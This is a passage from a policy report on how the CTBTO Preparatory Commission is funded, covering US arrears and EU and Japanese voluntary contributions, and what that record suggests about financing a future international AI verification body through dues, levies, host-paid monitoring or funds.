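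| Commission | No | End of 2025 | about 84% |
| OPCW | Yes | Late November 2026 | about 75% |

The OPCW's figure might have improved in the last five weeks of the year, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The 2024 figures are comparable, and the Commission's collection rate that year was about 20 percentage points higher than the WMO's. A few years of data from three bodies cannot establish a general rule, but they do not support the idea that states pay more reliably when a treaty is in force.

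The United Nations has a similar problem on a much larger scale. The United States owed it $4.26 billion on 30 September 2026, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a Congressional Research Service report. Of this, $1.31 billion was for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. The UN's regular budget for 2026 was $3.45 billion, and the US share of 22% was about $759 million. The United States therefore owed about 21 months of regular dues, even though it has ratified the UN Charter.

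Part of the United States' peacekeeping debt comes from its own law. The UN charges the country 26.15% of peacekeeping costs, but in 1994 Congress capped US payments at 25%. If the United States pays only up to the cap, it leaves 1.15 of those 26.15 percentage points, or about 4% of its bill, unpaid each year, and the UN adds that amount to the country's debt. The cap has been in place for three decades, even though the United States has had a treaty obligation to pay throughout.

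American payments to the World Trade Organization (WTO) stopped in early 2025 for a more general reason. Trump had ordered a 180-day review of every international organisation the United States belonged to, according to another Reuters report, Fidelity's *Exclusive-US pauses financial contributions to WTO, trade sources say*. A WTO spokesperson said the American contribution had been on its way but "got caught up in the pause of all payments to international agencies".

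Other governments besides the United States also leave treaty bills unpaid. States that belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970, share the cost of its review conferences. Most pay, but some sums due since 1995 were still outstanding in July 2024, according to a financial report by the United Nations (2024).

### Treaty, size or politics?

The Commission's payment lists allow another test of whether a treaty matters. Ratifying states might be more willing to pay because they have formally accepted the whole treaty. At the end of 2025, 100 of the 178 ratifying states (56%) had paid that year's dues in full. Of the nine states that had signed but not ratified, four had paid in full: China, Egypt, Israel and Russia.

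Nine states are too few for the difference between 56% and 44% to mean much. Of the five that had not paid in full, three (Nepal, Somalia and Yemen) are among the world's poorest countries, and Nepal had paid its 2026 dues in full by August. Russia is the most informative case, because it paid in full despite having revoked its ratification.

The size of the American share, the largest, explains why a shortfall is damaging but not why it happens. China's share of the Commission's budget is only about two percentage points smaller, and China paid in full in 2025, as did Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France. If large bills alone caused governments to fall behind, several of these states should have been in arrears too.

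A large share makes one government's refusal to pay more damaging. If the United States owed 10% of the budget and paid nothing, the Commission would lose about $15 million a year instead of $33.7 million. A large share can also create political resistance to paying, as the cap on peacekeeping payments suggests, so size and politics are not fully separate causes.

Politics in Washington best explains the timing of changes in American payments. They fell behind under George W. Bush, recovered under Barack Obama, were mostly up to date in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Neither the treaty's status nor the size of the bill can explain these changes, because the treaty was not in force at any point and the American share stayed close to 22%.

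US payments to several unrelated organisations also fell behind at about the same time. The Trump administration is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies and has delayed or stopped payments to others. Koblentz (2026) reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The United States evidently does not always pay bodies it considers useful. Stricker (2026) noted in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had identified two of the affected agencies as directly advancing American security.

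Another possible explanation is a quarrel over nuclear testing. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very low-yield test at Lop Nur in June 2020. The monitoring system's data on the event are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). An administration that believes the accusation might well conclude that the network is not worth the money, or it might equally want better data to prove its case. But the quarrel would not explain why the United States also fell behind on its payments to the OPCW and the WTO.

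The American budget calendar is another possible explanation, because it tends to delay American dues until late in the year or the next one. This helps explain why the United States was not on the August list, but not the fall from 2024 to 2025, because the calendar was the same in both years. For 2026, Congress kept the account that pays the Commission at its 2025 level, so there was no lack of money.

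Affordability is an even weaker explanation, because the Commission's entire 2026 bill to the United States is less than 1% of what the United States owes the UN.

### What entry into force would add

A binding treaty could still help a little. When a department cannot fund all its programmes in full, officials can argue that a treaty obligation should come first. A ratified treaty might have protected the Commission in this way when the State Department cut its payment in 2007. If the wording of Dallafior's email means that the United States had paid part of its 2026 dues to the OPCW, then the OPCW had received at least some protection of this kind.

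That protection works best in ordinary years, when an administration intends to pay most of its bills and has to rank them. It offers little when an administration reviews or stops payments to international organisations in general.

Entry into force might also change states' legal obligations less than it seems. In June 2026 the EU described paying assessed contributions as one of the signatories' "legal obligations", although the treaty was still not in force. On that view, which Canada shares, the 1996 resolution already obliges states to pay, and entry into force would replace one binding duty with another. The change would matter more to those in Washington who regard the present payments as voluntary, because they would lose their best argument for that view. Even then, Congress would still have to approve the money and the State Department would have to send it.

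Entry into force would also require the Senate to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority. If 67 senators supported the test ban, the United States would probably pay more reliably than it does now. But that would be because of the political support, which could fade, rather than the treaty itself. The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty by such a majority in 1997, and 29 years later the OPCW was preparing to stop work because American money had not arrived.

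If the United States pays nothing in 2026, it will end the year owing the Commission between about $52 million and $58 million for 2025 and 2026. That debt would be large enough for it to lose its vote under the present rule, but not under the treaty's milder one.

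## What does voluntary funding add?

Voluntary contributions pay for useful work that the Commission's budget leaves out, but they are far too small to replace a large payer's dues. The European Union, one of the biggest donors, has given more than €36 million since 2006, an average of about $2.1 million a year, or 1.4% of the present budget. The United States left roughly ten times that yearly average unpaid in dues in 2025.

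### Money, equipment, people and stations

The first voluntary cash contribution was small. In November 2001 the Netherlands gave €15,882.30 to help experts from developing countries attend programmes at the Secretariat, according to CTBTO's *Kingdom of Netherlands Cash Contribution*.

Donors do not have to be signatories, or even states. The European Union donates although it has not signed the treaty and, unlike its member states, owes no dues. The OPEC Fund for International Development, a development lender owned by oil-exporting countries, gave $100,000 to bring experts from developing countries to the Commission's technical meetings, according to CTBTO's *Major contribution by OPEC to pilot project for the participation of experts*.

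Much of the support is equipment or software. In 2025 France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, donated DTK-QUALITY, a program that automatically checks the quality of stations' data so that operators can find and fix faults. It also lent the Secretariat a SPALAX-NG, which detects radioactive xenon, to train staff and station operators before the model goes into wider use. The Norwegian research foundation NORSAR donated software that shows how well the seismic stations are working, and CTBTO reports that it also supplied 20 years of historical data. Such contributions are hard to price, but they give the Secretariat the work of specialists it would otherwise have to hire.

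For the 2026 inspection exercise in Namibia, Canada agreed to provide two gamma-radiation imagers, which show where radiation is coming from, along with manuals and training. It also granted C$556,400 to pay a mapping-data expert for 18 months and ship equipment to the exercise, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Support for Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise*. The grant, spread over two years, equals about 12% of Canada's 2024 dues of C$4,672,603, which are recorded in Global Affairs Canada's *Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization*.

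Governments also lend people. Australia, France, South Korea and Russia provided experts or junior staff free of charge in 2025, according to the CTBTO. Russia still did so two years after revoking its ratification of the treaty.

The largest contribution in kind may be what host states spend to run stations. The treaty requires hosts to pay for auxiliary seismic stations, so that spending is not really voluntary. But some hosts also pay for stations that the Commission's budget could cover. At the end of 2025 there were 183 certified stations outside the auxiliary network, and the Secretariat had contracts or similar arrangements for only 151 stations of any type. At least 32 of the 183 therefore had no such arrangement. Their hosts presumably pay to run most of them, as the United States does for its own stations.

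### How the Commission accepts a gift

The Secretariat uses a website for registered users to post project proposals that need money, and governments can look there for something to support. If an offer's purpose fits the Commission's policies and aims, the Executive Secretary can accept it without asking the members. However, CTBTO's financial rules require the Commission's consent first if a gift could cost it money, now or later. This safeguard is sensible because a donated detector still needs spare parts and maintenance.

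The rules are more detailed for a state that wants to build or upgrade a monitoring station with its own money. The state sends a work plan to the Secretariat, which checks it against the budget, estimates what the station will cost after certification, and informs the Commission. The state then reports on progress every six months. It gets no refund, and the station must meet the same standards as any other. Once the Commission approves the costs of certifying and running the station, they go into the regular budget, so work that one state paid for can create a lasting expense for all the others.

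When a donor gives cash, the donor and the Commission usually agree in writing on what the money is for. The model contract for donors to CTBTO's 2025 science conference, *Agreement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization*, limits the money to that conference. The donor pays in one sum within seven working days of the final signature, and the Commission keeps any interest. In return, the donor's logo appears on a "Contributors' Welcome Wall" at the venue.

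The Secretariat puts most cash gifts into a special account, separate from the General Fund. It takes 7% of any cash gift above $10,000 to manage it, according to CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions Resources*, and uses part of this income for interns' living allowances. About 20% of the regular budget goes to things other than verification, so the 7% charge may be too low. But the extra cost of managing a gift is probably well below 20% of its value, because one more project does not need another personnel office.

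Auditors check the special account along with the rest of the Commission's books. The Executive Secretary must tell the members about every gift and state the value of in-kind gifts in a note to the financial statements.

### The European Union's record

The EU gives money through Council Decisions, legal acts that its member governments adopt together. It has adopted nine for the Preparatory Commission since 2006 (the first three were called Joint Actions). The European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session of Working Group* (2026) gives the total as more than €36 million.

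CTBTO (2010) announced an EU gift of €5.28 million, the EU's largest at the time. The next amount comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/699/CFSP* (2012). CTBTO's *EU adopts 3m euro voluntary contribution* (2015) reports a smaller gift three years later, and CTBTO put the 2018 gift at more than €4.5 million. The latest amount comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the activities of the Preparatory Commission* (2023). The table's figures for 2006-2008 and 2020 are the EU's running totals minus the known amounts.

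| Decision | Amount | Months since the previous decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006, June 2007 and July 2008 | about €5.5m in total | 15, then 13 |
| July 2010 | €5.28m | 24 |
| November 2012 | €5.19m | 28 |
| October 2015 | €3.0m | 35 |
| February 2018 | €4.5m | 28 |
| June 2020 | about €6.2m | 28 |
| September 2023 | €6.29m | 39 |

The 2023 money covers three years, so it comes to about €2.1 million a year. At $1.17 to the euro, that is 1.6% of the Commission's budget, slightly above the long-term average of 1.4%.

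The European Union's early funding decisions paid for training, and the 2008 decision also supported xenon monitoring and technical help for African countries. By 2020 the EU was paying to maintain auxiliary seismic stations and test new software for the data centre. It has also bought equipment for on-site inspections, some of it for the exercise in Namibia.

The latest decision, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2023/2064* (2023), divides €6.29 million among nine projects over three years, an average of about €233,000 a year for each. The projects include better software, xenon measurements, repairs to auxiliary stations, an introductory course on inspections for African countries, and a mentoring programme for women starting careers in science and engineering.

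The EU adds its own controls to those of the Preparatory Commission. Its executive, the European Commission, signs an agreement with the Preparatory Commission and supervises the spending. The EU's foreign policy chief reports on the results to the EU's member governments. The agreement must require the Preparatory Commission to give the EU's contribution publicity "appropriate to its size", in the words of the Council of the European Union.

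### Japan and the xenon measurements

In February 2017, Japan gave $2.43 million, its largest gift up to then. According to CTBTO's *Japan gives US$ 2.43 Million to boost nuclear test detection* (2017), Japan had made two smaller gifts around the start of 2014, $737,000 for powerful computers to track airborne radioactivity and $455,000 for verification and a group of senior figures who campaign for the treaty. The three gifts total $3.6 million, about a third of Japan's dues for 2026.

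Most of the purposes listed for the 2017 gift concerned radioactive xenon. An underground nuclear explosion produces this gas, and some of it can leak into the air even when the solid debris stays below ground. But nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so a station can detect it when nobody has tested a weapon. Analysts need to know the normal level at a place and how it varies with the wind before they can recognise an unusual reading.

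Japan's money bought a transportable detector for Horonobe, in the north of the country, and paid for hosting another at Mutsu, as *High-density configuration experiment of noble gas measurement systems in Japan* explains. Both began operating in early 2018. That year the Secretariat also decided to put a third detector at Fukuoka, in the south-west, so that all three would be within about 1,000 kilometres of the permanent xenon station at Takasaki. The third did not start operating at Fukuoka until January 2025.

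By 2023, EU money was keeping the first two detectors running, according to Bare (2023), a member of the Secretariat. The campaign was still officially temporary more than seven years after it began, when *Updated status and analysis of ongoing temporary noble gas background measurement campaign* (Bare, 2025) presented the results. As of March 2024, Japan's atomic energy agency planned to continue until March 2026 (JAEA, *Noble gas joint measurement project with CTBT in Horonobe and Mutsu*).

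The project shows what voluntary money can do. Japan lies close to North Korea and had an obvious interest in better xenon monitoring, and the data help every signatory. The main risk in donating equipment is that it keeps costing money after it has been bought. The detectors Japan paid for might have stopped running early without EU support.

The Commission's annual report names 13 donor states for 2025. Japan and Germany are not among them, but the same report credits Japan with supporting the xenon project that year and Germany with helping auxiliary stations. Some of this support may have come from gifts made in earlier years. The list also gives no amounts, so it is a poor guide to who is giving most.

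### Paying for what the budget leaves out

The auxiliary seismic stations are the best argument for voluntary funding. Their hosts have to maintain them, and *International collaboration for sustaining CTBTO International Monitoring System auxiliary seismic stations* (Sundod, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that many struggle with old equipment, harsh conditions and changing technical requirements. Bangladesh owes only about $15,300 a year in dues, and maintaining one station may well cost it more than that.

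Donors can fill this gap without reopening the question of who should pay. Sundod and colleagues, who work for the Secretariat and so are not neutral, report that money from the EU, Italy and Germany has made stations in Bangladesh, Indonesia and Senegal more reliable. More concretely, two Indonesian stations started sending data to Vienna again in 2025. Indonesia uses the same data for tsunami warnings, so it has its own reason to keep the stations working.

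There is a real risk that hosts will stop maintaining their stations if they expect donors to repair them. But refusing to fund repairs would also hurt the other signatories, who all lose the data if a poor host lets its station fail.

Voluntary money also lets willing states go ahead without waiting for 187 governments to agree on a larger budget. This matters most for on-site inspection, which American law bars American dues from supporting. Canada, South Korea and the EU helped with the Namibia exercise. China has not ratified the treaty, but it gave substantial technical support to a 2025 field test in Slovakia that helped prepare for inspections. There, experts conducted the first trial of inspection seismic surveys using distributed acoustic sensing, which measures ground vibrations along a cable.

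### Donors' priorities

Donors choose what they pay for, and they tend to prefer projects with a clear purpose and a visible result. They are unlikely to want to pay for routine running costs such as the Secretariat's electricity. The Secretariat's most pressing need is to replace old equipment throughout the monitoring system, but the only station maintenance project in the EU's latest decision is limited to the auxiliary network.

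The problem is that few donors volunteer to pay for routine work, so it depends almost entirely on dues. This does not mean that donors are distorting the Commission's work. The Secretariat writes many of the proposals itself, and some of the EU's projects, such as helping countries set up centres to use the data, are among the Secretariat's own priorities. Donors sometimes pay for large repairs too, as the United States pledged to do for station HA4.

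Earmarking can also leave an important function dependent on donors' goodwill. The project that brings experts from developing countries to technical meetings began as a pilot funded only by voluntary money, and 17 states had contributed by its third year. The EU and Italy supported it in 2025. These meetings shape how the Commission verifies the test ban, so helping poorer members take part should arguably be an ordinary cost of running the Commission. If donors stopped contributing, some members would still be entitled to attend but would have no one with the right expertise to send.

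### Can the Commission plan on it?

The EU has made voluntary contributions at intervals of about one to three years, and since 2010 each has been between €3 million and about €6.3 million. The 2023 decision gave the EU and the Preparatory Commission six months to sign an agreement and expires 36 months after they sign, so it runs out between September 2026 and March 2027 unless the EU extends it. Three years is a short funding period for an organisation whose stations have to work for decades.

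In practice the EU has been fairly dependable. It has adopted a new decision every time since 2006, through the financial crisis and several changes of leadership, and has paid for work on xenon since 2008. The United States is under a much firmer obligation to pay, but has fallen badly behind on its dues twice in the same period. A donor's payment record may predict whether it will pay next year better than whether the payment is compulsory.

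The EU is a dependable donor, but its donations are too small to fill the present gap. Signatories left about $24 million of their 2025 dues unpaid, more than 11 times what the EU gives in an average year. Everything the EU has given since 2006, about $42 million, would cover US dues for only 15 months. The $12.4 million that signatories gave up from an old cash surplus equals almost six years of EU donations.

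Most existing gifts could not cover unpaid dues because they are restricted to particular projects. The Secretariat cannot use a grant for a course in Africa to pay a station operator in Fiji. New, unrestricted gifts could help, but the governments most able to make them are mostly large contributors already, and they have just agreed to freeze the budget. In May 2026 the EU urged every signatory to pay its arrears, but it did not offer to cover the shortfall.

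A state can also give generously while owing a large amount in dues. The United States is on the list of donors for 2025, a year when it paid less than half of its dues. Its 2011 pledge of up to $25.5 million to rebuild HA4 was more than ten times Japan's 2017 gift, and the station is now certified. But such gifts do not reduce what the United States owes, and the Secretariat cannot spend them on the other stations that American dues are supposed to maintain.

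## How could an AI verification body be funded before a treaty binds states?

An international AI verification body would check whether states and companies were keeping to an agreement on AI. Until governments sign such an agreement, they owe the body nothing, so its money would have to come from voluntary donors, companies, or states that pay for monitoring on their own territory. Once governments have signed, they could charge every signatory, as the Commission does, but they would need a resolution like the one of 1996.

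The Commission is only a partial model for an AI verification body. It has collected dues for almost 30 years without its treaty entering into force, but negotiators had finished the treaty's text before it adopted its first budget. By then, 142 states had signed the treaty, and the Secretariat knew what kinds of station it had to build. Governments have not agreed on what an AI verification body should check, how many sites it should watch or what equipment it would need.

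An agreement does not look close either. When the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they issued a joint declaration that covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks, but its full text does not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to promote a "Manchester Compact" that would include incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). But it needs the support of the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out.

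### Who would owe money, and when

| Starting point | Who owes money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed text | Nobody, unless a state or company promises to pay or a national law makes it pay | National AI safety institutes |
| Signed text, not yet in force | Signatories, if they pass a resolution to that effect | The Commission |
| Treaty in force | States that have ratified | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |

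The Commission's members owe dues only because they also adopted the 1996 resolution, since signing a treaty does not normally oblige a state to pay. If the signatories of an AI agreement did not adopt a similar resolution, the verification body would receive no dues between signature and entry into force, when it would need to hire inspectors and buy equipment.

Negotiators could shorten that gap by requiring very few ratifications. China has tried this with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had decided to ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson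 Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026).

WAICO could therefore start billing soon, but it might have only three members to bill. If it used the UN scale and the other two members were at the minimum rate, China would pay 99.99% of the budget. The Commission had a much broader funding base from the start because its members owed dues as soon as they signed.

### What existing bodies and proposals provide

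WAICO has the most detailed funding rules of any new AI organisation discussed here, though its job is to promote cooperation and common standards, not to carry out inspections. Its members will pay yearly contributions based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates the world's mail, and its Council may also consider their level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the founders chose the postal model. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the gifts do not distort WAICO's purposes. A state can leave with a year's notice but must still pay its dues.

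The UN's scientific panel on AI started with much less. The General Assembly appointed its 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The panel assesses AI's opportunities and risks, and released a preliminary report on 1 July (UN, 2026). The Assembly asked Secretary-General Guterres to support it "within existing resources". When a reporter pointed out that there were no resources and asked how the UN would manage, Guterres replied that he was sure there would be many ways to find the money, and that member states would meet their obligations, starting with paying their dues (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). For now, three UN bodies provide the panel's secretariat.

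A report by the Secretary-General discusses voluntary financing for AI, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. But the report concerns "capacity building" (mainly helping poorer countries develop and use AI), not verification.

National AI safety institutes have more money but no common budget. In 2024 the British institute had £100 million (about $132 million) and the American one had $10 million (Curl, 2024, *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*). Each government funds and directs its own institute. The institutes share information as a network, but in 2024 they had no formal procedures for coordinating their work.

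*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban the largest training runs, track AI chips and put inspectors in data centres. The members of an Executive Council would pay for the regular budget, according to a scale of contributions they set themselves. At first the Council would have only two members, the United States and China. It would adopt the budget by consensus, so either could block it.

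The same draft includes a plan for the years before the treaty, starting with research on verification methods. Later, the United States and China would test ways to check how chips are used. Scher and colleagues also recommend pilot projects using satellite data and public information. They don't say who would pay for this preparatory work, which is the part of the draft that most resembles what the Commission does.

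Philanthropists have provided some of the money so far. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on chips with built-in verification features. They expected a programme announced in 2025 to provide another $2-10 million for such hardware, though not all of it for verification. Most of the specific problems they identified were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

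Alternatively, one government could pay. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the United States develop verification methods in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, with a defence contract for the chip company Nvidia. This work could start without an international agreement, but China would have good reason to distrust instruments designed by its main rival. Baker and colleagues suggest letting expert attackers, such as intelligence agencies, try to defeat new devices before mass production. If the Chinese government could run such tests itself, it might accept a device it had not built.

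AI companies' proposals from late 2026 do not depend on a shared budget. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, OpenAI's chief scientist had already suggested that companies individually adopt "common limits" and not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Each company would then bear its own costs. But if rivals and governments wanted independent proof that a company had stopped at a limit, someone would also have to pay for the verification.

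### A $100 million budget on the UN scale

Curl compared the budgets of 20 international organisations and estimated that an AI body that enforced standards would cost $50-500 million a year. Suppose it costs $100 million a year, about two-thirds of the Commission's budget, and its members split the cost using the UN scale.

If the states that stay out have a combined UN rate of w, everyone else's bill rises by

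w / (1 − w).

For the United States alone, w is 0.22 and the increase is 28%. With China, w is 0.42 and the increase is 72%.

| State | All UN members join | Without the United States | Without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $22.0m | — | — |
| China | $20.0m | $25.6m | — |
| Japan | $6.9m | $8.9m | $11.9m |
| Poland | $831,000 | $1.07m | $1.43m |
| Bangladesh | $10,000 | $12,800 | $17,200 |
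| Burundi | $1,000 | $1,280 | $1,720 |

The remaining members could instead keep their bills unchanged and accept a budget of $78 million or $58 million. They could afford either option, since even in the most expensive case Japan would pay only slightly more than it owes the Commission now.

Access would be a bigger problem than money. Shock waves cross borders, so the monitoring system detected North Korea's nuclear tests even though North Korea has never signed the treaty or paid anything. Checking what runs on a computer chip probably requires physical access to the chip. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most advanced AI development. If neither country joined, Japan would pay 72% more for a body that could not inspect most of the relevant sites.

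Their own design avoids this by making those two countries the only payers. If the United States and China divided $100 million in proportion to their UN rates, they would pay about $52 million and $48 million. But the body would lose about half its income if either stopped paying. By comparison, the Commission lost 16% of its dues in 2025, mostly because one member fell behind.

### Shares based on computing capacity

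Members could also pay according to how much AI computing capacity they have. Curl argues that dues should reflect how much a member gains from an organisation. His examples are the International Maritime Organization, which bases dues on the size of each member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization, which bases them on each member's share of trade.

If, for illustration, the United States had 70% of the world's capacity, China 15% and all other states together 15%, the American bill for a $100 million budget would be $70 million, more than three times what it would be on the UN scale. This seems fair if most inspections take place in American data centres. But if the United States stayed out, everyone else's bill would rise by 233%, and if it joined but did not pay, the body would lose 70% of its income.

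Curl would cap each member's share. With a cap of 40%, the United States would pay $40 million, and China and the rest of the world would pay $30 million each, twice what their capacity justified. The cap is safer, but it removes much of the fairness that was the reason for using the scale.

Members would also have to agree on what to count. At the same Chinese Foreign Ministry press conference in November, a reporter cited a Reuters story that about 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports to the mainland. If the world had 10 million comparable chips, a $100 million budget would come to $10 per chip, or $6 million for the chips in Hong Kong. China could reasonably object to paying for chips that were still in storage. Members would have a similar dispute over whether the owner's country or the host country should pay for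 American companies' data centres abroad.

Cheating to save on dues would be less of a problem. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each, so hardly anyone would hide a chip to save $10 a year. States that hid chips would do so to break the agreement. But measurement is difficult even when no one cheats. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing use, and think that strict auditing could limit error to about 6% even if companies tried to evade the audits. An error of that size would change a $70 million bill by $4.2 million.

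The Commission's record is evidence against using such a scale, at least at the start. The Commission has avoided much argument by taking its percentages from the UN, which had already negotiated them. An AI body would have to negotiate new ones, using figures it could check only after it had inspectors. It could begin with the UN scale and change later, but the states whose shares would rise would then have a strong reason to resist.

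### A levy on AI developers

A levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million for every $100 billion that AI developers earn. An international body cannot tax companies itself, so before a treaty exists the money would have to come through national laws or contracts.

Curl proposes a smaller version in which member states require leading AI companies to undergo audits and pay for them. When he wrote, about 45 companies had the resources to build their own large models. At around $200,000 each, their fees would come to $9 million a year (he rounds this up to $10 million), or 9% of the example budget. To cover the whole budget, each company would have to pay about $2.2 million, which matches the average he gives for what listed companies spend on complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US financial reporting law.

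Companies that build advanced AI can afford to fund a verification body. The harder problem is that its inspectors would depend on money from the firms they inspect. A company might threaten to stop paying after an unfavorable report, and inspectors who expected that might soften the report without being asked.

A developer can limit what outsiders publish even without funding them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic gave the plausible reason that the details could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had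 made redactions. But readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust, which would be harder if Anthropic also paid METR's salaries.

Governments could collect the levy themselves, at one rate for every developer, so that no company could withhold its share from an inspector it disliked. The body's members would set the rate when they adopted the budget. But if developers' revenue fell by a quarter, the levy would raise only $75 million unless members increased the rate to 0.133%.

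The Commission has never charged companies, but the dues it receives from the United States suggest an advantage of a company levy. Those dues compete with other programmes for money every year. A fixed levy that American law sent straight to the verification body would avoid that competition, but Congress would have to pass the law and could amend it later.

### Hosts that pay for their own monitoring

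If on-site monitoring cost $60 million of the $100 million and each site's host paid for it, members would share only $40 million. The American bill on the UN scale would fall from $22 million to $8.8 million, though American data centres would have to pay for the inspectors at their sites.

Inspectors would add proportionally more to the cost of a small site than a large one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site before a medium-sized training run. If each inspector costs $200,000 a year, a full-time pair costs $400,000, which is 80% of the price of the smallest monitored cluster but only 0.04% of the price of a $1 billion data centre. Owners of small clusters would probably move their chips into larger facilities, which the treaty encourages.

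Anthropic has already offered to host outside monitors. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Using several organisations makes it harder for the company to influence them all, but the company could still ask them to leave because they would be there at its invitation.

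Governments can also lend inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one possible verification authority as a technical body whose staff would come from certain signatory countries. If those countries kept paying the staff's salaries, the common budget would be smaller. The Commission has borrowed experts in this way, but only as a small addition to its own staff.

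The Commission has had mixed results from having hosts pay for stations. The auxiliary seismic stations, which their hosts pay to run, deliver less of their data than the primary seismic and infrasound stations. Many of those hosts are poor, however, and a company with a large data centre rarely would be. The United States would also probably repeat DiNanno's complaint about paying twice, unless it got credit for what American hosts spent.

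A more serious difference is that a monitor in a data centre watches its own host all the time. A seismic station mostly records events in other countries, so its host usually has no reason to interfere with it. If data centre hosts pay for monitoring, they should pay the verification body, which would hire the inspectors and buy the equipment. A host that stopped paying would then owe the body money but would not gain control of the monitor.

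### A fund paid in at the start

Governments could pay for several years in advance. A fund earning 3% a year after inflation would need about $853 million to provide $100 million a year for ten years, or $3.3 billion to do so indefinitely. Under the UN scale, the United States would pay $188 million toward the ten-year fund.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has drafted funding rules that offer a partial precedent. The rules are for a centre to advise states on investment disputes, and they would let members make annual, multi-year or one-time contributions. The centre could put the money in trust funds and charge fees, and internal and external auditors would check its accounts.

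The Commission's history is the strongest argument for such a fund. American payments have risen and fallen with the administration. If the United States had paid several years' dues in advance in 2024, when it was mostly up to date, the Commission would have had the money in 2025. An AI agreement might also begin in a period of unusual alarm, and governments could lose interest before the inspectors were trained.

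Few governments like to pay ten years ahead, though, and doing so would take away one way to discipline a wasteful organisation. They would also have to guess how much it needed. The Commission underspent in its early years and later spent far more than planned on building its network. An AI body could easily do the same, so members would need a rule that kept unspent money in the fund and a date for deciding whether to add more. A three-year fund of about $283 million would be a more realistic request.

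### Coalitions of willing payers

Ten governments could start work without waiting for anyone else if each gave $10 million, which is no more than the American institute's 2024 budget. They might make their pledges conditional on the total reaching, say, $80 million, so that nobody would pay for a body too small to be useful.

Curl reports that voluntary contributions provided more than 75% of the World Health Organization's budget and 95% of the International Organization for Migration's. He nevertheless thinks that an AI body should be able to carry out its main functions even if all its voluntary funding disappeared, because it would have to make decisions that angered powerful members. As a warning, he cites the early response to the coronavirus, in which some observers believed that the World Health Organization delayed declaring an emergency because it feared upsetting China and losing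 its contributions.

He also relays three rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. She would require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap any donor's share of a programme's budget, and define in advance which conditions donors may attach. With a cap of 20%, for example, a programme would need at least five donors and would lose at most a fifth of its money if one left.

The Commission's experience suggests that donors to an AI verification body might give reliably but not give much. The European Union has kept renewing its support for the Commission, but the sums are small, and donors have preferred defined projects to routine running costs. That preference suits the period before a treaty text exists, when most of the work is projects such as building a prototype or holding a trial inspection. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements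 About AI Development* (2025) that effective verification methods could help bring about an agreement. If so, even a few million dollars could be very useful at that stage, though it would not pay for permanent inspectors.

The designs also differ in how much they would lose if the United States or American companies paid nothing for a year:

| Design for a $100 million budget | Loss in that year |
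|---|---|
| UN scale, all members | $22m |
| United States and China only | $52m |
| Computing capacity, no cap | $70m |
| Computing capacity, 40% cap | $40m |
| Levy on developers | American developers' share of revenue |
| Hosts pay for monitoring | $8.8m, plus monitoring at American sites |
| Ten-year fund, already paid in | Nothing until the fund runs out |
| Ten equal donors, including the United States | $10m |

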